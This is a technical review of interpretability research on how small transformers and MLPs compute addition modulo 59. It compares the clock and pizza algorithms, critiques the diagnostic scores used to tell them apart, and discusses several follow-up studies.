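McCracken and colleagues provide the broadest evidence about the neurons' inputs. They trained both transformer designs (attention rates 0 and 1) with one to four layers, along with plain MLPs. Each layer had 1,024 neurons. They tried ten learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.0025, and many weight-penalty strengths, with ten random seeds for each combination.

They fitted each neuron's pre-activation with waves in a and b, then replaced the real values with the fitted ones and measured the accuracy again. A combination of settings passed only if all ten networks still answered every pair correctly, and a large part of the grid passed.

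Sums of separate waves were enough to describe the neurons in every layer of the plain MLPs, but only in the first layer of the transformers. From the second layer on, a transformer neuron could be a sum of separate waves, a wave in a + b, or a mixture of the two. With the best settings, almost all second-layer neurons of a two-layer transformer were sums of separate waves, but these settings made up a very small part of the grid.

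Products in later layers are compatible with both accounts, since the first ReLU layer has already created them. The result for the first layer supports Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' account. If attention had multiplied the two inputs, replacing the first-layer neurons with sums of separate waves should have destroyed the networks' accuracy.

The fits do not rule out some multiplication, however. A neuron with a large simple part and a small product is still best described by the simple form, and small products may increase the right answer's lead without changing any answer. McCracken and colleagues also trained with Adam and a penalty of at most 0.001, while Zhong and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 2. These values are not directly comparable, because AdamW shrinks the weights directly and a penalty acts through the gradient, so it is unclear whether the grid includes conditions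 like those that produced Model B.

McCracken and colleagues fixed *b* at 5 and plotted one neuron each from Model A, Model B and an MLP. After they relabelled the inputs, all three curves were cosines of frequency 1. This doesn't show whether attention in Model B multiplies the two inputs, because a clock neuron's input is also a cosine in *a* when *b* is fixed.

They also varied the number of neurons from 512 to 16,384 while keeping the embeddings at 128 values, and trained 500 networks of each design at each size. A single wave fitted the neurons better as the layer grew, because fewer neurons carried a weaker wave at a second frequency. This result concerns neurons that mix frequencies, not products of the two inputs, but it means the single-wave model was least exact at 512 neurons, the size of Model B.

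### The product term in some first-layer neurons

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues qualify their main claim in an appendix. In networks with trainable attention, the input to some first-layer neurons combines the usual sum of separate waves with a second-order wave in a + b at the same frequency. They detect these neurons from faint patches away from the diagonal a = b in a plot of the total activity of the clock network's group. The other networks' plots lack these patches. They attribute the patches to "a few neurons" but do not count the neurons.

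They conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinear layer, too weak to give every neuron of a frequency the second-order form found in later layers. Attention does multiply the two inputs, so the disagreement is over how much the network relies on that multiplication.

The variance explained by principal components understates the answer, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that a neuron's input is

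cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) + ε cos(w_k(a + b) + 2φ)

The first two waves have a combined variance of 1, and the third has a variance of ε²/2. Two components explained more than 99% of the variance in the clock network's group, so the third wave can have at most 1%, which limits ε to about 0.14.

A ReLU neuron is active for about half of the inputs, so it passes on about half of the product. The first two waves reach the right answer's score only through the doubled frequency that the cut-off creates, which is much weaker. Averaged over neurons with evenly spread phases, and scaled so that the first two waves contribute 1 when a = b, the right answer's score is

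|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| + 0.17

The first term averages 0.64, so a product with 1% of the variance can add about a quarter as much to the score as the disc does. The product helps most for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, where the disc is weakest. But the score would still vary from 0.17 to 1.17, a factor of seven, so products this small cannot by themselves explain why Model B's correct logits hardly depend on a − b.

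### Pizza-like networks with trainable attention

The full-attention pizza that Zhong and colleagues obtained at width 1,024 suggests that trainable attention need not multiply at all.

| Network | Width | Attention rate | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 128 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.9937 |
| Wide network | 1,024 | 1 | 0.156 | 0.995 |
| Model B | 128 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.3336 |

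By both scores, the wide network is slightly more pizza-like than Model A, which cannot multiply in its attention layer. The wide network's attention weights have probably become nearly constant, since weights that responded strongly to the embeddings would normally make the gradients for the two inputs differ. Zhong and colleagues needed several tries to obtain this network, so it does not show how common the outcome is.

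The wide network is also a problem for the claim that all these networks are alike. Two networks with fully trainable attention differ as much in their scores as Model A and Model B do. If both send a disc to the MLP, something else must explain the difference in their scores.

Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza pattern fade while training a network with ordinary attention, which raises the same question. Some of the principal components they isolated may not yet have formed circles, and their plots cover a single run.

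If the pattern fades because attention learns to multiply, the disc in the pre-activations should turn into a circle at the same time. But the published clock network still had a disc at the end of training, at least at frequency 21. The disc may instead remain while later weights learn to mask its effect, for example through partner circles at twice the frequency, as in the network of Yip and colleagues. Plots of the logits cannot distinguish these two explanations, but principal components of the pre-activations at the same stages of training could.

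### The disc and the asymmetric gradients of Model B

The evidence from Model B appears contradictory. The disc in its pre-activations means that the neurons receive something close to E_a + E_b. A network that uses only this sum has a gradient symmetricity of 1, but Model B's is 0.33.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret low scores as a sign that the neurons' phases for a and b differ. This interpretation fits networks that receive the embeddings side by side, but not the disc at frequency 21. If every neuron had the same angle between its two phases, the score would be the cosine of that angle, so a score of 0.33 would require an angle of about 70 degrees. The group's activity would then peak almost 12 steps from a = b, but it peaks at a = b. The small products allowed by the 1% limit are not enough to explain the score either, because by the calculation above they would lower it only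 to about 0.95.

The simplest remaining explanation is that Model B uses the pizza algorithm at frequency 21 and the clock algorithm at other frequencies. Computing the principal components of Model B's other frequency groups would test this.

The gradients could also be asymmetric even when every circle sends a disc to the MLP. This is an inference from the equations, and neither group reports it. Gradients depend on the network's behavior at points that no real input reaches, so they can reflect a sensitivity that plays no part in addition modulo 59.

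Attention is a likely source of such sensitivity. When E_a changes by a small amount dE_a, the vector that reaches the MLP changes by

Σ_j A_j W_j dE_a + Σ_j dA_j W_j (x_a − x_b)

The first sum is the effect of changing the value while the attention weights stay fixed. The second is the effect of the change in the weights, dA_j, and is zero in Model A. The weights also respond differently to the two inputs. The head computes its scores at the position of b, so E_a is only attended to, while E_b is attended to and also provides the query that scores both numbers.

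For example, part of b's attention score for itself could be proportional to the squared length of E_b. The embeddings of all 59 numbers lie on a circle and have the same length, so this part is the same for every real input and does not multiply the two inputs. But lengthening E_b slightly would change the score and shift the attention weights, while changing E_a would not affect this part of the score. The gradients with respect to E_a and E_b would therefore differ even though the network only added the two embeddings.

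Zhong and colleagues guarded against one form of this problem by projecting some of the gradients onto the six largest principal components of the embeddings. This removes directions in which the embeddings barely vary, and Model B's gradients were still asymmetric afterward. But the projection keeps changes in length, because they lie in the plane of the circle.

Recomputing Model B's gradient symmetricity with the attention weights held fixed would show how much of the asymmetry comes from those weights changing with the inputs. A score near 1 would mean that these changes cause the asymmetry, but it would not show that the network uses them on real inputs.

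### Two networks from 2026

Studies of other networks have located the multiplication more directly, with opposite results.

When Kim and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer with one fixed image for each letter, attention formed the products at every frequency the network used. With 256 different images per letter, the same design failed to generalize, even when they widened it. It succeeded once they put an extra MLP before the attention layer. This MLP sorted the images into clearer clusters by letter.

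At the start of image generation in this second version, the possible answers lay on a ring in the inputs to the later MLP, as the clock algorithm predicts after attention. A sum of embeddings could not produce this ring, because the sums E_a + E_b over all pairs with a given answer average to zero, so the centres of all 23 answers would be at the same point.

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) found the reverse in a transformer trained on a harder task. Each input was a sequence of up to a few assignments followed by a sum modulo 59, such as c = 1, b = 17, b + 19. The network had two attention layers with one head each, then a single MLP with 512 neurons. The second attention layer, directly before the MLP, therefore had to find the two numbers to add.

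Exoo and colleagues compared the vector entering the MLP with the sum of the two numbers' separate contributions, which they computed from the number embeddings and the head's linear map. The cosine similarity was close to 1, far above that for randomly shuffled numbers. They then discarded the attention weights and fed the plain sum to the MLP. This reduced network was correct on 99.94% of the pairs, all but two of 3,481. It also lacked the skip connection around the MLP, so no products of the two inputs could have reached the logits by that route.

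The plotted example neuron had a pre-activation very close to a sum of two cosines, one in each number, as in the simple neuron model. The reduced network applies the same linear map to both numbers, so the two phases must be equal and each frequency must give a disc. The MLP therefore receives the pizza algorithm's input, even though attention in this network was free to multiply the two numbers.

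Neither study settles whether attention multiplies the two inputs in Model B. The network of Exoo and colleagues used attention to fetch numbers from changing positions, which may favour attention weights that do not depend on the numbers' values, and their analysis covers one training run. Both studies' networks give the answer at a separate position, whereas Model B gives it at the position of b. The two studies show that trained attention may or may not multiply the inputs, so each network has to be checked separately.

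### The intervention that would decide it

The nearest equivalent for Model B would be to freeze its attention by replacing each head's attention weights with their averages over all 3,481 input pairs, then rerunning the network with everything else unchanged. If the logits barely changed, attention would have contributed no multiplication that matters.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because freezing the attention weights also removes terms that depend on a alone or b alone, such as a wave in a multiplied by another wave in a, and the MLP may rely on these.

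A more precise edit would remove only the interaction. For each of the 128 coordinates of the attention layer's output, the researcher would tabulate the values over all pairs (a, b), subtract the interaction and pass on the rest. The MLP and the skip connection around it would both receive a sum f(a) + g(b), which keeps the separate waves in a and b but none of their products.

If Model B is an exact clock, this edit would reduce its accuracy to about chance, one in 59, because an exact clock has only interaction terms at its frequencies. If Model B adds the inputs and leaves the multiplication to the MLP, it should keep nearly all its accuracy. A hybrid would lose some circles and keep others. The remaining circles could keep overall accuracy high despite the loss, so the researcher should compare the logits one frequency at a time.

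Two other networks could serve as controls. The edit cannot change Model A, because its attention output has no interaction to remove. In the p = 113 network of Nanda and colleagues, where two heads multiply the inputs, the edit should weaken the waves at frequencies 35 and 52 more than those at 14, 41 and 42.

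## How reliably the signatures classify a single network

Removing the interaction from an attention layer takes separate work on each network. The scores that Zhong and colleagues proposed for classifying trained networks automatically take less work. Circularity requires only the embeddings, distance irrelevance only the logits, and gradient symmetricity one round of differentiation. A few wrong labels among hundreds of networks would hardly change the overall pattern, but a researcher with a single network needs to know how far to trust its label. Neither group has measured an error rate, which would require networks whose algorithms are known by other means.

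### Networks that neither label covers

Most of the transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained fail the first test because their embeddings are not circular. About a third of the one-layer networks have circular embeddings, compared with 9.95% of those with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. The labels clock and pizza therefore do not apply to about nine tenths of the deeper networks.

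Zhong and colleagues show two kinds of embedding that they left out. In one, the first principal component rises in a nearly straight line once the numbers are in the right order, so the first and last numbers are far apart instead of next to each other as on a circle. In the other, the first three components trace a curve like a Lissajous figure, the path of a point that swings at a different frequency in each direction.

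The circularity score works well on the first kind. The best-fitting wave accounts for only 6/π², or 61%, of a straight line's squared length, so the average over the four components would be 90% even if the other three were pure waves.

The score handles the second kind less well. In an exact Lissajous curve every coordinate is a pure cosine wave, so the curve would score 100% even though no two coordinates form a circle. The curves that Zhong and colleagues excluded were presumably less regular. A researcher should therefore plot the components in pairs as well. The score also ignores the fifth and sixth components, where Model A has its third circle.

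The circularity filter can't always be applied. Zhong and colleagues considered circularity not well defined for networks with an equals sign or with separate embeddings for the two numbers, so for those variants they plotted every network that reached 100% validation accuracy. Removing the filter from their main experiments made the plots noisier.

### Cut-offs and sample size

Zhong and colleagues give two cut-offs for distance irrelevance. They describe values from 0 to 0.4 as typical of the pizza and 0.4 to 1 as typical of the clock, but they draw the boundary at 0.6 in their plots. A network that scores 0.5 is a clock by the first cut-off and a pizza by the second, and the difference a − b could still account for up to 75% of the variance in its correct logits. Models A and B, at 0.17 and 0.85, are far from both cut-offs. Zhong and colleagues do not state how many of their networks score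 between 0.4 and 0.6.

Gradient symmetricity has one cut-off, at 98%. Networks above it resemble the pizza algorithm, but there is no second cut-off below which a network counts as a clock. Model B, at 33%, and a network at 90% would both fall below the 98% cut-off.

The sample of 100 triples matters less than the cut-offs. No similarity can exceed 1, so an average of 0.98 limits how widely the individual values can spread, and the standard error with 100 triples is at most 0.02. Sampling can therefore push a network across the line only if its true score is within a few hundredths of it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues removed even this source of error by computing the score over all 59³ triples on a GPU. (Their appendix gives the number as 205,370, but it is 205,379.)

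### How noise affects distance irrelevance

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an exact clock, so for a real clock it compares two imperfections in the correct logits, the variation that depends on a − b and the variation that does not.

Distance irrelevance can be misleading. Suppose that the correct logit for every pair is 1 + 0.01 × |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| plus a random error. Distance irrelevance is about 0.96 if the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01, and about 0.31 if they have a standard deviation of 0.001. The first value is typical of a clock and the second of a pizza, although both networks follow the same procedure and differ only in the size of their errors.

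Reporting the size of the variation alongside the ratio would reveal this error. In an exact pizza with one circle, the standard deviation of the correct logits is 48% of their mean, but in the example it is about 1% in the first case and 0.3% in the second.

Distance irrelevance is computed from the raw value of the correct logit, although only differences between logits affect the network's predictions. Adding the same number to all 59 logits for a pair shifts the correct logit but leaves every probability unchanged. If that number varied with a − b, a clock could have a low distance irrelevance. Weight decay probably keeps any such shared number small, since adding it does nothing to reduce the training loss. Subtracting the average of each pair's 59 logits before computing distance irrelevance would remove it.

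### Different procedures with the same scores

Distance irrelevance depends only on the outputs, so it cannot separate two procedures that produce the same logits. Gradient symmetricity sometimes can, as the following function shows. Let (x, y) be the sum E_a + E_b on one circle, and let the score of candidate c be

Q = [(x² − y²) cos(w_k c) + 2xy sin(w_k c)] / (x² + y²)

This function exactly doubles the angle of the sum and discards its length. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the sum is (0.5, 0.134), and doubling its angle gives (0.866, 0.5), the position of 1. Dividing by x² + y² removes the pizza's factor, so the logits equal cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the clock's formula. The division is always defined at p = 59 because no two numbers are exactly opposite each other.

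The function and an exact clock therefore agree on all 205,379 logits, and distance irrelevance is undefined for both. But the function depends on the embeddings only through their sum, so its gradient symmetricity is 1, while the clock's is 0. Under the rules of Zhong and colleagues, the function is therefore neither a clock nor a pizza.

A ReLU network could only approximate the division, but in the constant-attention network that Yip and colleagues studied, partner circles brought the logits close to those of this function.

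Both scores fail to separate an exact clock from a network of simple neurons whose phases for a and b vary independently. Suppose that such a network has no attention and many neurons, with phases spread evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons gives the logit

Q = F · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

where F depends only on the lengths of the two embeddings. All embeddings on the circle have the same length, so the correct logit is the same for every pair, as in a clock.

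The gradients also match the clock's. The gradient with respect to E_a has a part along E_a, proportional to cos δ, and a part perpendicular to it, proportional to sin δ, where δ = w_k(a + b − c). The formula is symmetric in the two inputs, so the gradient with respect to E_b has the same two parts relative to E_b. The second gradient is therefore the first rotated by the angle between the two embeddings, and the cosine similarity of the gradients is cos(w_k(a − b)). This equals the clock's value for every pair, and its average is 0.

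MLP-Concat comes close to this case. Asymmetric gradients therefore do not show that a network multiplies the two embeddings before the first neurons.

A hybrid network can also give a misleading result. If some circles run the clock and others the pizza, the correct logit is a constant plus a function of a − b. Without noise, distance irrelevance is therefore 0, however little the pizza circles contribute.

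| Procedure | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance | Label by the 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pizza | 1 | 0 | Pizza |
| Exact clock | 0 | Undefined; near 1 with random errors | Clock |
| Direction of the sum only | 1 | Undefined; near 1 with random errors | None |
| Independent phases, no attention | 0 | Undefined; near 1 with random errors | Clock |
| Equal shares of clock and pizza circles | About 0.5 | 0 | Pizza, since distance irrelevance decides |

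The last case seems rare in practice, because almost all the networks with low distance irrelevance that Zhong and colleagues trained had nearly symmetric gradients. Independent phases are a greater concern, because ordinary training produces them in MLP-Concat.

### The re-test of 2025

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed both scores for MLP-Add, MLP-Concat, Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0. MLP-Add networks had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, and MLP-Concat networks had the reverse. The two transformer designs lay between these two and overlapped substantially. Attention 1.0 networks covered a wide range, while Attention 0.0 networks stayed closer to MLP-Add.

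From this they conclude that neither score always separates the two transformer designs, and that the scores only detect whether the neurons' phases for a and b differ. They also compare the designs by the maximum mean discrepancy between their networks' average scores, which cannot exceed about 1.41 with the kernel they used.

| Designs compared | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
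| Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 | 0.7726 | 0.2109 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 1.0 | 0.9842 | 0.7268 |
| MLP-Add and Attention 0.0 | 1.2755 | 0.7739 |
| Attention 1.0 and MLP-Concat | 1.2559 | 1.1093 |
| Attention 0.0 and MLP-Concat | 1.3802 | 1.2443 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 1.3833 | 1.2501 |

Gradient symmetricity separates the two transformer designs much better than distance irrelevance does, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge in the caption to their plot. The distance between the designs on gradient symmetricity is 0.77, which they label an extremely strong difference in their table. They also describe the distance between the designs as small. It is the smallest in both columns, but 0.77 is not small in absolute terms.

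Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the distances to MLP-Add that the transformers are far from adding their embeddings, which fits poorly with the discs they found in the same designs. These distances need careful interpretation because, as with the peak positions, MLP-Add networks have no spread in gradient symmetricity, so even a slight departure in another design can count as a large distance.

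The overlap between the transformers would mean the scores had failed only if every Attention 1.0 network were a clock. Zhong and colleagues never claimed this, and their own full-attention network of width 1,024 scored as a pizza. If trainable attention sometimes produces a pizza, an accurate test should place some Attention 1.0 networks among the Attention 0.0 networks. The re-test labeled each network by its design. To measure errors, it would have needed an independent label, based on the shape of the network's pre-activations or on an intervention.

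The training settings also limit the comparison. Zhong and colleagues trained their transformers with the same learning rate and weight decay, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00075 and a weight penalty of 0.000025 for Attention 1.0, and 0.00025 and 0.000001 for Attention 0.0. The difference in attention, the threefold difference in learning rate and the 25-fold difference in weight penalty could each contribute to the gap of 0.77.

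The low weight decay may also explain part of the overlap in distance irrelevance. It may have let partner circles survive, as in the networks of Yip and colleagues, and these could have hidden some of the pizza's dependence on a − b. An Attention 0.0 network could then score like a clock on distance irrelevance while still adding its embeddings. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also mention no circularity filter, so their sample may include networks that Zhong and colleagues would have excluded. The re-test is therefore good evidence that the scores cannot safely be applied to networks trained under other conditions, but weaker evidence that they misclassify Zhong and colleagues' 2023 networks.

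The claim about phases fits MLP-Add and MLP-Concat, because independent phases give the clock's scores, as calculated above. It fits the transformers less well. The neurons of Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0 peak in similar places, at a distance of only 0.03, but their gradient symmetricity differs by 0.77. The two distances aren't fully comparable, because the first compares individual neurons and the second compares network averages, which vary less. Still, the contrast suggests that something besides the phases lowers the symmetricity of Attention 1.0, such as attention weights that respond to small changes in the embeddings.

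Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the wide range of Attention 1.0 to how far the neurons move their centres of mass away from equal phases and how well the network's frequencies "intersect", which presumably means how well the strong pairs on one circle cover the weak pairs on another. They give no figures for either factor. Plotting each network's gradient symmetricity against the average distance of its neurons' peaks from a = b would test the first directly.

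### What later papers mean by "clock"

The label is now also applied to networks that the scores were not made for, and its meaning has shifted. Zhong and colleagues place the clock's multiplication in attention, while Yip and colleagues describe the clock as an algorithm in which the MLP multiplies its inputs and the logits lack the pizza's factor. None of the later papers below bases its conclusions on either of the two 2023 scores.

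*The Discrete-Log Clock* uses the embeddings and neurons as evidence for a clock in modular multiplication. The embeddings contain four frequencies once the numbers are ordered by their exponents, and 496 of the 512 neurons have more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency. A pizza would also show both features, since it uses the same circles and tuned neurons. McCracken and colleagues found that groups of neurons in Model A and in a clock network form very similar patterns.

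*The Discrete-Log Clock* takes the diagonal stripes in its heatmaps as a sign that the neurons respond to the sum of the exponents. A neuron that depends only on this sum would produce unbroken stripes, while a simple neuron with equal phases would produce separate patches, because its input also contains a factor that depends on the difference between the exponents. The heatmaps would be more informative if the paper measured how unbroken the stripes are, but it judges them by eye. The paper also notes that it does not prove the algorithm it describes is the only possible one.

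Distance irrelevance would be easy to compute for this network, using the difference between exponents in place of a − b. The exponents add modulo 112, which is even, so some pairs lie exactly opposite each other on a circle. The pizza algorithm would get no signal from that circle for those pairs.

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. They describe the standard addition network as a clock and add in a footnote that other algorithms may emerge. To check the mechanism, they removed selected Fourier directions from 100 networks, 20 for each of five combinations of tasks. Accuracy fell by at least 0.961 in every one. This shows that the networks depend on periodic waves, but pizza networks do too, so the test cannot tell the two apart. The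 distinction matters little for their main question, whether the two languages come to represent the same answer in the same way.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied the clock label to three language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which added numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They fitted helices to the models' activations and then replaced the activations with the fitted values. At the position where the models give their answer, a helix for a + b restored much of the correct behaviour. They regard computing this helix as the core of the clock algorithm, so they count all three models as clocks.

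This evidence supports the claim that the models represent the sum on circles, but it does not exclude the pizza algorithm, which also ends with a point in the direction of a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark's analysis of GPT-J resembles the account of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues in one respect. Most of the important attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them, and the inputs to the important neurons in those layers consist mainly of separate waves in a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the trigonometric step, and they cite the pizza as a reason to suspect that the clock may be only one of several methods.

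Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a case in which a circular embedding was a poor guide to the computation. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, but it answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 as plain numbers rather than by moving six steps round the circle. Later layers turn 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of layer 18's activity from such a question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or 114. A probe could not reliably find the circle of months for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

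The model performs this addition with circles too, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. Feucht and colleagues traced much of it to 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching these off lowered accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Each neuron in this model multiplies two weighted sums of its input, whereas a ReLU neuron computes one weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one number from the first sum and the other from the second, so they multiplied the two inputs directly inside the MLP. This design matches neither of the mechanisms that Zhong and colleagues contrasted in 2023, which were attention that multiplies and ReLU layers that compute absolute values.

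## When two circuits count as the same algorithm

Zhong and colleagues use the word algorithm for what a network does on a single circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for the strategy of the whole network, from single neurons to the final scores. Two networks can use the same algorithm in one sense but not the other, so part of the dispute is about how to describe the networks rather than about the data.

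Papers arguing that clock and pizza circuits implement the same algorithm have described that algorithm in two ways. In May 2025, McCracken's paper called it an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In December, Moisescu-Pareja's paper described it as one geometric map, which different networks compute in different ways.

### From exact to approximate cosets

The Chinese Remainder Theorem replaces a sum with a large modulus by several sums with small ones. If p is a product of factors with no common divisor, a number's remainders on division by those factors determine it modulo p. McCracken and colleagues give the example p = 91 = 7 × 13. Suppose a + b leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists among the numbers below 91. Each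 list is a coset, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed divisor of p.

A network can find the common member by adding waves. At p = 91, a wave of frequency 13 repeats every 7 numbers, so cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is 1 for every candidate c in the first list. A wave of frequency 7 repeats every 13 numbers and is 1 for every candidate in the second list. The sum of the two waves is 2 at c = 10, which is in both lists. At 24, which is in the first list and one away from a number in the second, the sum is 1.89. At 3, which is in the first list but far from every number in the second, it is 0.03.

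Because 59 is prime, it has no nontrivial factors to use. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem at composite moduli, but their networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that did not. Neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike, which led the researchers to loosen the definition.

An approximate coset is a run of neighbours on one circle, made by starting from a number c and repeatedly adding and subtracting the difference between neighbours on that circle. At p = 59 and frequency 17 this difference is 7, so 55, 3, 10, 17 and 24 form an approximate coset around 10. If 10 is the right answer, its neighbours 3 and 17 score almost as high on this circle. But at frequency 3, 17 scores −0.62, so its total over the two circles is 0.38, against 2 for the right answer.

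McCracken and colleagues prove that a simple neuron (one whose input is a wave in a plus a wave in b) fires only on approximate cosets. For example, when b is 46, a neuron of frequency 17 with both phases zero fires for 29 of the 59 values of a, which are 0 and its 14 nearest neighbours on either side. The proof is short because, as they acknowledge, every sinusoidal function has this property. The argument therefore depends mainly on their finding that first-layer neurons are simple.

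The resulting algorithm is a template that uses about log p randomly chosen frequencies and gives each one neurons whose phases pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer.

### Why about log p frequencies are enough

A wrong answer can rival the right one only if it lies close to it on every circle. Each extra random frequency makes that less likely by a roughly constant factor, and there are only p − 1 wrong answers, so the number of frequencies, m, needs to grow only with the logarithm of p. For a lead of 0.156 per frequency with probability one half, the condition of McCracken and colleagues reduces to m > ln p, or about 4.5 frequencies at p = 91.

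Their derivation is partly heuristic. It replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, and gives every circle the same weight. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of random quantities, also gives logarithmic growth without the parabola, though with a larger constant. For p = 59, a lead of 0.1 per frequency and probability one half, it gives 11 frequencies, while their formula gives four.

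To test how the number of learned frequencies grows with the modulus, McCracken and colleagues trained fully connected networks at 21 moduli from 3 to 4,999, and transformers at 16 moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors, such as 720. Logarithmic curves closely fitted the number of frequencies in all three designs. The learning rate and weight penalty also changed with the modulus, so the curves do not isolate the effect of the modulus.

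The link to the exact theorem is looser than the shared logarithm suggests, because the two logarithms are upper limits that arise for different reasons. A number p has at most log₂ p prime factors, but a prime such as 4,999 has only one, and the exact theorem does not help in that case.

Results differ between composite moduli. At p = 66, 5,000 networks were enough to show that all the designs preferred frequencies that give exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues take this as strong evidence for their account, because the networks seem to favour the structure the theorem describes. At p = 91, fully connected networks with 100,000 different random seeds learned all frequencies about equally often, just as at the prime 89. They also take this as support, because it suggests that networks do the same thing at prime and composite moduli. If both results support their account, it makes no prediction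 about which frequencies a network will prefer.

### What the approximate theorem excludes

An exact clock fits the template because its neurons would fire when a + b lies on some arc of the circle, and such an arc is an approximate coset of answers. McCracken and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features, and they compare their template to breadth-first search, a procedure for exploring a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures.

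They also refer to the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. They place the approximate theorem at the level of the problem. Under Marr's scheme, the clock and the pizza could still be two procedures for one problem, which is close to what Zhong and colleagues claimed.

A network would fall outside the template if, for example, it added a and b as whole numbers and subtracted 59 whenever the sum reached 59. It would need a neuron such as ReLU(a + b − 58). For b = 20, this neuron fires when a is between 39 and 58. A run of consecutive numbers is an approximate coset with step 1, so the neuron still passes the coset test. The network as a whole fails because it has no set of waves at several frequencies, so the frequency requirement excludes more than the coset requirement does.

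Llama-3.1-8B comes close to this case, since it adds months as plain numbers and only later converts the total to a month.

One-layer networks without learned embeddings use every available frequency, far more than log p, yet their neurons still fire on approximate cosets. They follow the template if we treat the coset structure as essential, but not if we also require the number of frequencies to be about log p.

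McCracken and colleagues also try to extend their account to the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside because their embeddings were not circular. In a network trained at p = 91, plotting two principal components with the same frequency gave a circle, and plotting two with different frequencies gave a Lissajous curve. This explains the Lissajous curves well. They conclude that it explains every non-circular case, but it does not explain the embeddings that form a nearly straight line, because a straight line is not a single wave. The networks with those embeddings are a natural place to look for a network that adds the inputs as whole numbers and then reduces the sum modulo p.

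### One map, several routes

In the December paper, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the two transformer designs share the shapes of their internal representations as well as a template, and that all four designs they study follow the torus-to-circle map.

Part of this description applies to almost any successful network. If the embeddings lie on circles, the pairs (a, b) start on a torus. If the scores on a circle peak at a + b, the answers end on a ring. Every layered network also splits its function into steps, because each layer passes its output to the next. So a network could depart from this description only if its inputs or outputs had a different shape, for example if it placed the numbers on a line, or if it passed through a shape other than a torus, disc or circle.

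In a narrower version, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ask whether networks learn "either a universal manifold, or linear projections of it", where the manifold is the torus. Unlike the disc, the clock's circle is not a linear projection of the torus, so any network whose first ReLU layer receives the clock's circle would be a counterexample.

The disc route also cannot compute the sum of two antipodal angles, because all such pairs have the centre of the disc as their midpoint. The torus route has no such gap. At p = 59 no pair of inputs is exactly antipodal, so the gap matters less if the task is to add integers mod 59 than if it is to add arbitrary angles.

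### Antipodal pairs, margins and missing circles

When the modulus is even, this gap causes errors. At p = 66, the numbers a and a + 33 are opposite each other on every circle with an odd frequency, so the pizza's score is zero. On circles with an even frequency the midpoint is usable, but the candidates c and c + 33 get the same score because they lie on the same point. Whatever circles it uses, a network that follows the pizza formula would therefore give the correct answer and a wrong one the same score on 66 of its 4,356 input pairs, while the clock has no such pairs.

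McCracken and colleagues trained constant-attention transformers at p = 66. Any that answered every pair correctly must have used more than the pizza formula. An accompanying pizza would be enough, because its formula distinguishes c from c + 33 when the main circle has an odd frequency.

At p = 59 the difference shows up in the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. The proof that log p frequencies suffice assumes that every circle contributes a full-strength wave, as in a clock. In a pizza each wave is multiplied by |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, so the proof does not directly apply. The table gives the margins that the two formulas imply for Model A's three main frequencies (17, 3 and 44), with equal weights and no accompanying circles.

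| Difference between a and b | Clock, three circles | Pizza, three circles | Clock without frequency 17 | Pizza without frequency 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 26 | 1.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Removing a circle reduces the clock's margin by the same amount on every pair, but it removes most of the pizza's margin on some pairs and little on others. Both formulas still give every answer correctly with two circles because all the margins are positive, but a trained network has the least room for error where the pizza's margins are smallest.

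Those who count the clock and the pizza as two algorithms, rather than two implementations of one, can argue that these weaknesses belong to the procedure, because no adjustment of the weights on the main circles removes the tie at p = 66 or evens out the margins at p = 59. The clock and the pizza also pass different quantities to the ReLU layer.

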